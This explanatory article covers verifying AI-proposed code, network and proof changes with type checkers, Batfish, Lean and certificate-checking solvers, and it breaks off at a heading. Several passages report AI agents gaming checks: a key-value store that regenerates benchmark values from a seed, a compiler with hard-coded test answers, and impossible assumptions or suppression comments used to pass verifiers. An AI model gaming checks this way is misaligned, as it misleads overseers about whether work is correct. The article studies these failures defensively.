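# Checking an AI model's proposed changes with external verifiers instead of trusting the model

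## What it means to check a change instead of trusting its author

AI models now write software, change the configuration of computer networks and prove theorems, and people often use the results without reading them line by line. They still have to decide which results to accept. They can judge the model by its capability, training and past behavior, or they can check the work itself, whoever produced it, with a separate tool that accepts or rejects it by fixed rules.

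In this second arrangement, the proposer is the AI model or agent that offers a change, a program or a proof, and the verifier is the separate tool that passes or fails it. The verifier checks the proposal against a specification, which is a statement of what the proposal must satisfy, written in a form the tool can use. One example of a verifier is a type checker, which rejects a program that adds a number to a name. Other examples are a proof assistant, which checks every step of a mathematical proof, and a network analyser, which works out from a network's configuration files which machines can reach which others.

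If the verifier is reliable, the people who depend on it may not need to know whether the model proposing a change is competent, or even whether it is trying to help. How useful this is depends on what the verifier can check and which requirements nobody thought to specify.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose the task is to split 8,051 into two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it. Someone working by hand would try dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and would succeed on the twenty-third attempt, with 83. Someone given the answer "83 and 97" can check it with a single multiplication, regardless of who supplied the pair or how they found it. The check does depend on how the task is worded. Without the word "smaller", 1 and 8,051 would also be a correct answer, and a verifier would have to accept it.

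Many answers are hard to check on their own but become easy to check once the proposer adds some evidence. A certificate is evidence attached to an answer that a small independent program can check. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) uses the greatest common divisor as one of its first examples. Take the claim that 18 is the largest number that divides both 252 and 198. Two divisions show that 18 divides both. The extra numbers 4 and −5 show that no larger number does, because 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 18 and cannot exceed it. The person checking does not need to know how to find 4 and −5, or that such a pair always exists.

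Randomness can also reduce the computation needed for checking. UC Davis' *Lecture 10*, from a computer science course, describes a check on a program that multiplies two square tables of numbers (matrices), A and B, and returns a result S. The checker picks a random list of numbers r and compares S times r with A times (B times r). For tables of 1,000 rows, this takes about three million multiplications, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method of computing the product. The check always accepts a correct S and almost never accepts a wrong one. The checker has to choose r after receiving S, because an author who knew r in advance could build a wrong S that passes the check for that r.

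One can always check an answer by solving the problem again with a program one already trusts and comparing the results. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, call this the trivial checker. To rule it out, they ask that a useful checker run much faster than any program that solves the problem.

### What lies between a pass and acceptable behaviour

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, give letters to the parts of a check. A developer or agent revises an implementation P until an evaluator E accepts it against the requirements R under an environment model M:

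E(P, R, M) = pass

The environment model describes the conditions in which P will run and is unrelated to language models. The letter I stands for what the responsible people want, and W stands for the world in which P will run. E never handles either of these directly. The evaluator can be anything that returns a verdict, including a human code review, so a verifier in the sense above is one kind of E.

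Their running example is a key-value store, a simple database that keeps a value under a name and returns it on request. An agent was asked to make one faster, and its version had roughly six times the throughput and passed every correctness test. The agent had noticed that the benchmark's values were predictable, so instead of storing them, its code kept a seed and regenerated them when asked.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the key-value store |
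|---|---|---|
| I | What the responsible people want | A fast store that keeps whatever clients give it |
| R | The recorded requirements, or specification | Rules and performance goals, with no clause about keeping arbitrary values |
| M | The environment model | A benchmark with predictable values |
| W | The real world | Clients who send arbitrary values |
| P | The implementation | Code that regenerates values from a seed |
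| E | The evaluator | The tests and the benchmark |

The difference between R and I is the requirement gap. Omission is the obvious cause, but ambiguity can also cause it. For example, "prioritise VIP traffic" may mean different things to a networking team and a billing department. Requirements can also conflict or go out of date.

The model gap is the difference between M and W. Predictable test values are one example. Another is a proof that a program survives crashes, where the proof assumes that the disk writes out its data when told to but the actual disk does not.

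The evaluation gap is in the check. It exists when E accepts P even though P breaks R in some execution that M allows, most often because tests cannot cover every such execution. A sound proof can close this gap for fixed R and M because it covers every execution M allows, provided that the trusted computing base (everything that must work correctly for the verdict to be valid) is correct. The proof does not narrow the requirement or model gaps.

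Narrowing one gap does not necessarily narrow another. Unpredictable benchmark values would probably have exposed this key-value store's shortcut, but R would still have had no clause requiring the store to keep what clients send, and a different shortcut might have passed.

A false acceptance occurs when E passes P although P would violate I under at least one condition in W, within the intended scope of use. Any of the gaps can produce one. A false acceptance does no harm if the bad condition never arises or a later safeguard blocks the release. Not every failure in use comes from a false acceptance. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program for a graphics processor that runs correctly until a driver update leaves it too little memory. The program was acceptable when E passed it, but W then changed. A false acceptance is called reward hacking when the search for a better score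 selects a faulty P because the fault raises its score, as in the key-value store.

### Soundness, and why the author drops out

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a proposal that breaks the specification under the environment model. It is complete if it never rejects a proposal that satisfies the specification. In the notation above:

- Soundness: if E(P, R, M) = pass, then P satisfies R in every execution M allows.
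- Completeness: if P satisfies R in every execution M allows, then E(P, R, M) = pass.

A tool can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything, but no automatic tool can be both for arbitrary programs. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, and *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, concludes from this that any sound, automatic analysis can only give approximate results. Such a tool will therefore sometimes reject correct changes. When an AI proposes the changes, wrongly rejecting one is usually better than wrongly accepting one, because the agent can try again.

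Soundness makes the author's motives irrelevant because it is a claim about every program P, regardless of where P came from. A program that breaks R under M does not pass, whether its author was careless or hostile.

Passing a hundred tests is decent evidence that a program works if its author never saw the tests, but poor evidence if the author wrote the program to pass them. To judge how strong that evidence is, one has to ask about the author again, which the verifier was supposed to make unnecessary.

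Soundness removes the need to trust the author only for the properties stated in R, so a hostile author can still do anything that R does not rule out.

### The sorting example

A short specification can leave a lot open. For example, a specification for sorting a list of numbers might require only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two neighbours in the wrong order. Even a perfectly sound verifier would pass that program, so the problem is a requirement gap and not an evaluation gap.

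A second clause fixes this: "The output is a rearrangement of the input." UC Davis' *Lecture 11* also notes that ascending order is not enough, and requires the input and output to be equal as multisets, which are collections in which repeats count. For example, if the input is 3, 3, 1, the output 1, 3 is in ascending order and has the same distinct values, but it is missing a 3.

Checking the second clause directly is about as hard as sorting. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* avoids this by having the sorting program also return a certificate, a list of each output entry's original position. For the input 7, 2, 5 and the output 2, 5, 7, the certificate is 2, 3, 1 because the 2 came from position 2, the 5 from position 3, and the 7 from position 1. The verifier checks in one pass that the output is in ascending order. It then goes through the certificate, confirms that each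 position exists and holds the right number, and marks the position as used.

Without the marking, a program could return 2, 2, 2 with the certificate 2, 2, 2 and would pass, because every entry comes from the input. Marking lets the verifier reject the second use of position 2. The procedure fits in fourteen lines, takes time proportional to the length of the list, and has a formal proof of correctness. It works for any sorting method because the certificate depends only on the definition of sorting.

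So the two clauses exclude the empty list and every other wrong answer, but they don't cover speed, memory use or side effects. A program that takes a week to sort a thousand numbers satisfies them, and so does one that sorts quickly but also sends a copy of the list to a third party. Each of these properties needs another clause, and most need a verifier that can observe more than the input and output. The environment model is also incomplete. For example, the verdict assumes that no other program changes the list between the check and its use.

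Both outer gaps can sometimes be closed. Krentsel and colleagues describe a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. If the circuit only has to produce the correct sum modulo 256 under the ordinary rules of digital logic, then R can define that requirement exactly and M can contain all 65,536 pairs of inputs. This closes the gaps for that property alone. Timing, power consumption and behaviour at high temperature would each require extending R and M, and each extension could have gaps of its own.

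### Where the idea comes from

Researchers were separating the check from the author long before AI agents wrote code, mostly because they did not trust their own programs. Robin Milner's LCF, a proof-checking program built at Stanford in 1972, stored whole proofs, which filled the computer's memory. His successor system at Edinburgh kept only the theorems. Gordon recounts in *From LCF to HOL* that Milner made "theorem" a data type whose only predefined values were axioms and whose only operations were the rules of inference. The programming language's type checker blocked every other way of making a theorem. Users could therefore write complex, unreliable proof-search programs, because a bug in one might waste time but could not produce a false theorem.

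They still had to trust the kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that checks every proof step. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, contrasts this with a design that stores the complete low-level proof. Sceptics can then check the proof with a program they wrote themselves, and need to trust only that program and the logic.

Neither design helps if the definitions or the theorem's statement are wrong. In that case, Paulson writes, "the proofs mean nothing". He complains in particular that people in computer security have often formalised a system in a dubious way that favours the result they wanted. The rules can also be wrong. Gordon reports that the first rules for adding definitions to HOL, a descendant of LCF, seemed "obviously correct" until two users independently noticed that a definition could introduce a contradiction.

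Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, carried the idea from proofs to ordinary computation. Kompella and Adleman restate Blum's definition. If a program is right on all inputs, the checker must output CORRECT with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ, and if the program is wrong on the input at hand, the checker must output BUGGY with at least the same probability. The user chooses k, and at k = 20 the chance of error is below one in a million. These are completeness and soundness with a small allowance for bad luck. (A program that is right on this input and wrong elsewhere may get either verdict.)

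Their own checker tests a program that raises a number a to a power b and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Since aᵇ × aᶠ must equal aᵇ⁺ᶠ, the checker picks a random f, uses the same program to compute aᶠ and aᵇ⁺ᶠ, and checks whether the three answers are consistent with this equation. It first has to establish that the program is right for most exponents, which is most of the difficulty. For that one computation, the user no longer has to trust the program or the hardware and operating system that ran it.

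Certifying algorithms grew out of a bug in the software library LEDA. In 1991 LEDA added a program that decides whether a network of points and lines can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. Two years later a researcher sent in a network that the program had declared impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The method was known to be correct, but the programmer had made a mistake in implementing it. According to McConnell and colleagues, LEDA's developers Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher concluded that a program should justify its answers in a form the user can easily check. Blum and Kannan had mainly checked existing programs from outside, whereas a certifying algorithm produces evidence along with its answer, so the user doesn't have to trust the method or the code.

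The closest ancestor of this arrangement assumed an untrusted author from the start. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) considers how an operating system could safely run a stranger's program at full speed in its most privileged part. The system publishes a safety policy, and the stranger supplies the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. In Necula's fuller account, *Proof-Carrying Code*, the receiver uses the code itself to derive a logical formula that would guarantee safety, then checks that the proof establishes that formula. If someone tampers with the code on the way, the proof normally fails, and if it still passes, the altered code is also safe.

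A digital signature would only identify who wrote the program, and Necula observes that even trusted people make errors and sometimes act maliciously. With the proof, the receiver can trust the small proof checker and the safety policy instead of the author.

The policy covers only the properties its designer specified. Necula's main example is a routine that adds up the integers in a list. The policy requires the routine to read only permitted memory and to return an integer if it finishes, but it does not require that integer to be the sum. A routine that always returned zero could therefore carry a valid proof and be safe for the host to run, even though it would be useless to anyone who wanted the total.

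In Necula and Lee's experiments, checking a proof took between one and three milliseconds and was needed only once per program. The main practical difficulty was producing the proofs, and an AI proposer can take over that work. Krentsel and colleagues describe language models that write an implementation and its machine-checked proof together.

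## How type checkers, network analysers and proof assistants reach a verdict

Type checkers, network analysers and proof assistants accept different kinds of specification. A type checker mostly works with labels such as "number" or "text". A network analyser can check which packets get from one place to another. A proof assistant can check almost any claim that can be stated precisely, provided a person or an AI model finds the proof.

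### Type checkers

A type describes what kind of value something is. Here is a function that works out a delivery charge:

```
shipping(weight: Number, express: Boolean) -> Number
    if express then weight * 3
    else weight * 2
```

The first line is the specification. The function takes a number and a Boolean (a value that is either true or false) and returns a number. The type checker takes this text as its input and never runs it. It starts with the smallest parts and works outwards:

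- `express` is a Boolean, as the condition of an `if` has to be.
- `weight` and 3 are numbers, and multiplying two numbers gives a number, so `weight * 3` is a number. So is `weight * 2`.
- Both branches are numbers, so the whole `if` is a number, which matches the first line.

The function passes. If an agent replaced `weight * 2` with the text `"free"`, the branches would no longer have the same type and the checker would reject the change, even if no customer had ever chosen standard delivery. The checker needs only the function's first line to check the rest of the program. It treats any call that supplies a number and a Boolean as a number, so large programs are not much harder to check than small ones.

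Because a type checker does not run the code, it rejects some harmless programs. The expression `if true then 5 else "five"` always gives 5, but most type checkers would reject it because the branches have different types.

In a language with a sound type system, a program that passes the type check never applies an operation to the wrong kind of value, whatever the input. Some popular languages don't have one. TypeScript's designers, for example, knowingly left its type system unsound in places for convenience. Even with a sound type system, if the agent swaps the 3 and the 2, so that express delivery costs less than standard, the wrong function still passes every step of the check.

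More expressive types can rule out some of these mistakes. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* describes two kinds. A refinement type attaches a condition to an ordinary type, for example "an integer greater than zero". A dependent type can mention values, so the type of a matrix multiplication function can require the first matrix to have as many columns as the second has rows. Code that breaks the requirement does not compile. Somebody has to write these types, though, and according to the essay, a full formal specification of a messy real application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself.

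Most languages also let programmers overrule the checker. A cast is an instruction to treat a value as having a particular type. Some casts add a check when the program runs, while others rely on the programmer being right. In TypeScript, a comment containing `@ts-expect-error` suppresses the error on the next line.

*AgenticTyper* (2026) used AI agents to add type annotations to legacy software. When the agents could remove an error only by changing what the program did, they inserted a suppression comment instead and marked the suspected bug for a person to review. After each edit, a separate tool translated the code to plain JavaScript and compared the result with a translation of the original. Type annotations should not affect the translated code, so any difference meant that an agent had changed the program itself. Even if the type checker reports no errors on such a project, there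 may still be some on the lines with suppression comments, so a reviewer has to look at those comments as well.

The compiler for the programming language Rust also enforces memory safety, meaning that a program reads and writes only memory it is entitled to use. Inside a block marked `unsafe`, the programmer can use five features that the compiler does not check for memory safety. The Rust Book's *Unsafe Rust* chapter notes that the other checks still apply inside the block, and advises keeping these blocks small so that memory errors are easier to find.

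Rust's *unsafe keyword* page describes an `unsafe` block as code that the programmer asserts is safe, so anyone relying on those lines has to trust their author. The developers of the proof assistant Lean say that about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software come from unsafe code, and that programmers write down the relevant safety conditions only in comments. When an AI agent writes the code, a simple precaution is a second check that rejects any new cast, suppression comment or `unsafe` block, or sends it to a person.

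### Network analysers

Data crosses a network in packets. Each packet has a header with its source and destination addresses, and each router looks up the destination in a forwarding table to decide where to send the packet next. Engineers usually write configuration files rather than the tables themselves, and the routers compute the tables from these files and the messages they exchange. A mistake in one router's file can therefore misdirect packets at another router.

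The network analyser Batfish works out the forwarding tables before anyone applies the configuration to the live network. Its inputs are the configuration files of all the devices, a query, and an environment model, which lists the working links and the routes that neighbouring networks announce. Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023) report in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* that many large companies use Batfish.

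Batfish first parses the files. Every manufacturer has its own configuration language, so Batfish translates them all into a common form.

It then computes the routes by simulating the messages that routers exchange. In OSPF, a common routing protocol, each link has a cost and routers use the path with the lowest total cost. Each simulated router starts with the networks it is directly connected to, receives routes to others from its neighbours, adds the cost of the link and keeps the lowest-cost route to each network. The simulation repeats this until the routes stop changing.

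Fogel, Fung and colleagues, in *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, give an example based on a real university network. Router n2 was directly connected to a private network with the addresses 10.0.0.0/24 (a block of 256). The operators wanted to keep some outsiders away from it, so they configured router n3 to drop and log any packets for those addresses. But n3 was also set up to advertise its route for those addresses to its neighbours. Router n1 therefore learned two equally good routes to the private network, one through n2 and one through n3, and used both. As a result, the packets it sent through n2 arrived, but n3 dropped the rest.

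The settings on n2 and n3 each had a sensible purpose, and the fault appears only when you work out n1's forwarding table. Batfish computes that table, then runs a standard check for traffic that gets through on some paths but not others.

Batfish uses the forwarding tables to build a graph of the paths through the network, and labels each connection with the set of packets that can cross it. To answer a query, it places a set of packets at the starting point and moves it along the connections, keeping only the packets that each label allows. Where several paths meet, it combines the sets. In one example from Brown and colleagues, the query starts with every packet that uses TCP, a common transport protocol. Only those addressed to 10.0.3.0/24 reach a particular outgoing connection, and a filter there admits only ssh, a protocol for remote login. When the sets stop growing, the set at the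 destination is the answer. If the specification is "no packet from A reaches B", the set at B must be empty. If it isn't, Batfish shows the engineer a packet from the set as a counterexample.

Batfish uses 261 yes-or-no variables to describe a packet header, so it cannot list every possible header. It stores each set of headers as a binary decision diagram, which works like a flowchart of questions about individual bits. The diagram merges identical parts and skips questions that make no difference. Checking whether the destination is in 10.0.0.0/24 takes only 24 questions, because the other bits do not matter. The largest network that Brown and colleagues tested had 2,735 devices and nearly 16 million routes. Batfish analysed it and answered 100 reachability queries in about five minutes on a laptop.

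A pass covers every packet in the query, but only for the environment the engineer supplied and only if Batfish's model of the devices is accurate. A second mistake in the university example shows why the environment matters. A customer network had two blocks of addresses, and n2's configuration accepted routes to only one of them. While every link worked, traffic for the other block, 3.3.3.0/24, arrived through n1, so a reachability query for that block would pass, but nobody could reach those addresses if n1 failed.

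Batfish can catch this if someone simulates that failure. But simulation cannot cover all possible link failures or all possible messages from outside, as Beckett points out in *Simplifying Network Configuration*. Some other verifiers translate the routing protocols into logical constraints and search through all the possible stable outcomes. These give stronger guarantees but scale less well to large networks, according to Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *Explainable Network Verification via Localized Subspecification*.

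Both approaches analyse the routes a network settles on, which contain no information about delay, congestion or packets lost while routers switch from one set of routes to another.

### An access list with overlapping rules

An access list is a list of rules for letting packets through or dropping them. The rules often overlap. Routers normally apply the first rule that matches a packet, and drop any packet that matches none, so the order of the rules matters. Suppose the router in front of some servers has this list:

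1. Deny every packet to port 22.
2. Permit every packet from 10.1.0.0/16.

A port number indicates which service on a machine a packet is for, and port 22 is the usual one for remote login. A login packet from 10.1.0.0/16 matches both rules, and the router drops it because the "deny" rule comes first.

An agent now has to give a branch office access to the servers. It writes the rule "permit every packet from 10.2.7.0/24", which could go at the top or the bottom of the list:

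| Packet | Old list | New rule last | New rule first |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10.1.0.0/16 to port 22 | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| From 10.1.0.0/16 to another port | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| From the branch office to port 22 | Deny | Deny | **Permit** |
| From the branch office to another port | Deny | Permit | Permit |
| From anywhere else | Deny | Deny | Deny |

A verifier can find the difference by turning each list into a formula. Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies*, define the formula recursively, and one can build it from the bottom of the list upwards. It starts as "false", because a packet that matches no rule does not get through. Each "permit" rule turns the formula so far into "matches this rule, or (the formula so far)". Each "deny" rule turns it into "does not match this rule, and (the formula so far)".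 Let A mean that the port is 22, B that the source is in 10.1.0.0/16, and N that the source is in 10.2.7.0/24. The two versions are then:

- New rule last: not A and (B or N)
- New rule first: N or (not A and B)

The packets that satisfy only the "new rule first" formula are the login packets from the branch office, for which N and A are both true. No packet satisfies only the "new rule last" formula.

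The branch office has 256 addresses and there are 65,536 ports, so the new rule matches 16,777,216 combinations of source and port. The rule's position changes the outcome for 256 of them. A test packet from the branch office with a random port has a one in 65,536 chance of revealing the difference, but the formulas always reveal it.

SecGuru, a tool that Jayaraman and colleagues built for Microsoft's Azure cloud, computes such differences with Z3, a program that decides whether any values can satisfy a formula. Some of Azure's lists had a few thousand rules, and the analysis typically took a fraction of a second. Batfish's tutorial *Safely refactoring ACLs and firewall rules* uses a similar Batfish query to find the lines responsible for a difference.

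The verifier has to use the right convention for each device. Azure also has packet filters in which a matching "deny" rule takes precedence wherever it is in the list. Under that convention, both versions above have the formula "not A and (B or N)", so the position of the new rule makes no difference. A verifier that applied this convention to a router would wrongly report that the two lists were equivalent.

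Comparing versions also lets engineers easily specify that a change should have no side effects. In Batfish's *Provably safe ACL and firewall rule changes*, an engineer wants to allow web traffic to the 32 addresses in 18.18.18.0/27. The engineer confirms that the old access list blocks this traffic, then edits the list and confirms that the new one allows all of it. According to the tutorial, engineers typically stop there. A further query searches for any packet outside the intended traffic that the old and new lists treat differently. It returns a packet addressed to 18.18.18.32, because the engineer typed "/26" instead of "/27" and opened 64 addresses instead of 32.

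This last query is useful for checking an agent's changes because nobody has to list everything that should stay the same. However, the description of what should change must be accurate. In the branch office example, if the engineer describes the intended traffic as "everything from the branch office", the version with the new rule at the bottom fails because it still blocks logins. The version with the new rule at the top allows logins, so it fails if the engineer writes "everything except logins".

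### Proof assistants

In a proof assistant, a theorem has a statement and a proof, and the tool checks only whether the proof establishes the statement. An example that Lean's developers gave in a June 2026 talk shows why this distinction matters. A general-purpose AI had converted zlib, a data compression library, into Lean. The converted version passed the test suite, and the AI then proved a theorem about it. The theorem states that if a piece of data is no larger than the limit set for the output, compressing it at any level and then decompressing it gives back the original.

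A Lean proof can establish that decompressing compressed data always returns the original. No test suite could establish this, because there are far too many possible inputs. But the theorem does not require the compressed data to be any smaller, so Lean would also accept a proof of it for two functions that only copied their input.

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a value of that type, so checking a proof is a kind of type checking. For example, suppose that Lean already has these two facts about even numbers:

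- `zero` is a proof that 0 is even.
- `step` takes a number n and a proof that n is even, and returns a proof that n + 2 is even.

Then `step 0 zero` is a proof that 2 is even, and `step 2 (step 0 zero)` is a proof that 4 is even. Lean rejects `step 4 (step 0 zero)` because `step 4` needs a proof that 4 is even, and `step 0 zero` is a proof that 2 is even. This is the same kind of error as giving `shipping` text where it needs a number.

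People seldom write out the full expression for a proof themselves. They use tactics, small programs that search for a proof and build the expression. An AI model can write the tactics or the expression itself. Either way, the kernel checks that the final expression has the type given by the theorem's statement. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as containing only what is needed to construct and check expressions in Lean's logic. As in Milner's LCF, a mistake in a tactic cannot produce a false theorem unless the kernel also has a bug.

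An axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. The Lean Language Reference lists three that mathematicians use routinely, one of which makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Users can add their own, but the Reference's *Axioms* chapter warns that a false or inconsistent axiom undermines every proof that depends on it.

Lean has a placeholder called `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof so that people can check the rest of a file. It is an axiom that can prove anything. When the kernel accepts a theorem, the editor shows two blue ticks next to it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* section points out that the ticks appear even if the theorem relies on an earlier one that contains `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals this dependence by listing every axiom that a proof uses, directly or indirectly.

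Lean's `#print axioms` command does not reveal a bad theorem statement. In a Lean community (2022) discussion, a user posted two ways to derive 3 = 4 from 1 = 2. The first relied on an earlier result, 1 = 2, that was "proved" with `sorry`, and the command reported the `sorry`. The second made 1 = 2 an assumption in the theorem's own statement, and the command reported no axioms. Both reports were correct. The second theorem, "if 1 = 2, then 3 = 4", is true but useless. An agent that could not prove a difficult result could get a clean report in the same way by adding an impossible assumption, which a reader might not notice in a long statement with a dozen assumptions.

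The best protection is for someone other than the agent to write the statement. With a tool called comparator, a person puts the statement in a trusted file. The tool then builds the agent's proof in an isolated environment, rechecks it with the kernel and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. The Lean Language Reference recommends comparator only for high-risk situations, such as competitions with large prizes. Yet it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious" rather than "honest" when deciding how much checking a proof needs.

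A pass from comparator still depends on Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator itself, the isolated environment and the person who wrote the statement. Proofs that use compiled code for a long calculation depend on Lean's compiler too. Comparator cannot check these proofs, but their use of compiled code shows up in the list of axioms.

### Solvers and certificates

Verifiers such as Verus, which checks Rust programs, and Dafny, which has its own programming language, use an automatic solver for most of the proving. The programmer writes conditions that the code should meet. For the `shipping` function, one condition might be that express delivery never costs less than standard delivery when the weight is zero or more. The solver then searches for a counterexample, which would be a weight w such that w ≥ 0 and 3w < 2w. None exists, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the function passes.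 For the version with the rates swapped, the solver searches for a w such that w ≥ 0 and 2w < 3w. It returns "satisfiable" and gives an example such as w = 1.

A "satisfiable" answer is easier to trust than an "unsatisfiable" one because anyone can check the solution, here w = 1, by hand. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) points out that "unsatisfiable" on its own gives a reader nothing to check. Verus accepts a function if Z3 answers "unsatisfiable" to every query about it, so the verdict depends on both Z3 and the software that translates the program into queries. Both are large and change often.

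A solver can make its answer checkable by adding a certificate. Philipp gives a small example with two unknowns, x and y, which can each be true or false. There are four conditions, called clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No values of x and y satisfy all four. With only two unknowns, one can confirm this by trying the four combinations, each of which breaks one clause. With 300 unknowns there would be more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. The certificate avoids trying them by adding two more clauses, each with a hint that lists the clauses to use and the order in which to use them:

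- **Step 5 adds the clause "x", with the hint 1, 2.** The checker supposes that x is false. By clause 1, y must then be true. But that makes clause 2 false. So x cannot be false, and the checker accepts the new clause.
- **Step 6 adds the empty clause, with the hint 5, 3, 4.** By clause 5, x is true. By clause 3, y must then be true as well. But that makes clause 4 false. The checker reached this contradiction without supposing anything, so the original four clauses cannot all be true.

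The empty clause contains no literals, so no assignment can satisfy it. A certificate that derives the empty clause therefore shows that the original problem is unsatisfiable.

The solver may have searched for hours to find these steps, but the checker only follows the hints. If the hint for step 5 were 1, 3 instead, the checker would again assume that x is false and derive from clause 1 that y is true. Clause 3 would then be true, so the checker would find no contradiction and reject the step.

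The largest certificate in Philipp's tests took up 4.6 gigabytes, but the checker can still be simple enough to verify formally. The core specification that a person has to review for Philipp's checker is only 26 lines long.

Queries from program verifiers need longer certificates, because they involve arithmetic as well as true-or-false values. The certificate has to justify every simplification the solver made, along with facts such as "a number cannot be both above and below zero". Verus does not normally require certificates, but Philipp modified Z3 to produce them and built a system that checks them.

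A certificate shows that the solver answered the query correctly, but not that the query matches the program. Verus also has ways to bypass proof, such as `assume`, which makes the verifier accept a condition without checking it. Any condition after `assume(false)` passes, because the solver looks for a counterexample in which "false" is true, and none exists.

Using a solver saves a lot of work, but the results can be fragile. Leonardo de Moura, who created the Z3 solver, began Lean in 2013. According to Lean's developers, solver-based proofs of whole programs had been too brittle, and small edits to the code could break them.

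The table compares the three kinds of verifier and gives solver-based tools a separate row, because they combine features of a type checker and a proof assistant.

| Verifier | What a specification can express | Automation | Trusted computing base | Who writes the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type checker | What kind of value each part of a program takes and returns, and more with refinement or dependent types | Fully automatic in ordinary languages | The checker, which is usually part of a large compiler, and any code that uses an escape hatch | Language designers set the general rules, and the author of the code, possibly the AI agent, writes the annotations |
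| Network analyser (Batfish) | Which packets can get from one place to another, and how two configurations differ | Automatic, and takes minutes for networks with thousands of devices | Large: the parsers, the models of each manufacturer's devices, the routing simulation and the query engine | Network engineers, who can also use built-in checks |
| Proof assistant (Lean) | Almost any precise mathematical statement | Checking is automatic, but a person or an AI model has to guide or write the proof | A small kernel and the axioms, plus the compiler for some proofs | Whoever states the theorem, ideally not the author of the proof |
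| Solver-based verifier (Verus, Dafny) | Conditions on what a program does | Mostly automatic, with some help from the programmer | Large: the translation into queries and the solver, although certificates can remove the solver | Usually the programmer, or an AI agent |

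## Three views of how much a passed check is worth

People who work on verification disagree about how much a passed check should reassure people. Some argue that a checked result needs no trust in its author. Others treat the check as one safeguard among several and want people to keep judging the software after its release. Sceptics say that formal checks mostly shift trust to things that fewer people examine. All of them accept that a proof cannot show whether a specification is right, so they disagree about how much can still go wrong after the proof and what anyone can do about it.

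### A checked result needs no trust in its author

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (February 2026), Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, worries that people accept AI-written code without reading it. Even reading it might not be enough. Code reviewers missed Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, for two years, and it exposed the private communications of millions of users.

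Tests are weak in a different way, because a program can pass them and still fail on other inputs. Anthropic used a team of AI agents to write a 100,000-line C compiler that, according to de Moura, contains hard-coded values that satisfy its test suite. De Moura writes that "a proof cannot be gamed" because it covers every input.

The full argument runs as follows:

1. The verifier is sound against any author. In a proof assistant, this rests on a kernel of a few thousand lines.
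2. A specification is shorter than the code and easier to review.
3. The environment model fits the world, at least for the property in question.
4. AI is making proofs cheap enough for ordinary software.
5. Therefore, people can rely on a result that passes without trusting its author, and should spend their time deciding what to ask for.

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, illustrates premise 2 with Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The statement fits on one line, but most mathematicians could not check the proof. If both are written in Lean, the kernel checks the proof, and a person only has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as Fermat's. Miranda warns that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof.

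Few programs have a one-line specification, but de Moura suggests using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification instead. For a route planner, this could be a program that tries every route and picks the shortest. The AI then writes a fast planner and proves that its routes are always just as short. This works well for route planning, but nobody has an obviously correct program for "handle refunds sensibly". Miranda is more optimistic and thinks most of what people care about, including love, could in principle be put into mathematics, but doesn't show how.

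For premise 4, de Moura cites the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers become rarer among larger numbers. One mathematician working with an AI agent wrote a full Lean proof of it in three weeks. An earlier formal proof had taken dozens of people more than a year. This is good evidence that proofs are becoming less work to write. It is weaker evidence about software, because mathematicians had agreed on the statement of this theorem long before anyone tried to prove it in Lean.

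De Moura also wants the verifier to be independent of the AI's supplier, to avoid a conflict of interest. The essay recommends Lean, so De Moura has an interest too.

### What it takes to distrust the author in practice

Philipp, whose certificate checkers came up in the last section, applies the argument to a team of AI agents. An agent might weaken the specification, hide a command that bypasses the proof, edit the tests, exploit a bug in the checker or falsely report success. Philipp designs for an agent that behaves like an adversary rewarded for passing the checks, though he does not assume that agents are malicious.

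A person therefore reviews each specification, and the system then prevents the agents implementing it from changing it. An agent's evidence about its own work does not count, so a separate agent reruns every check from a clean start. The system never reports that something is verified without a "trust manifest", a list of everything users still have to trust, such as compilers, the programs that read input files, and the specification itself.

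A frozen specification can still be wrong. Philipp writes, "Zero trust moves trust; it does not remove it," and a sceptic would agree. People can at least use the manifest to see where the trust has moved.

One of de Moura's own examples shows why some developers want other checks too. An AI rewrites an encryption library, and the new code passes every test. But its running time varies slightly with the secret key, so an attacker who measures it precisely can learn something about the key. De Moura says that a formal proof of constant running time would catch this at once. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) concludes that "no single check suffices". It describes AI agents writing security software in Ada/SPARK, a programming language with its own proof tools. These tools had no built-in check for constant running time, so the project added timing tests. It also compared outputs with published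 correct answers and ran the software against independent implementations.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

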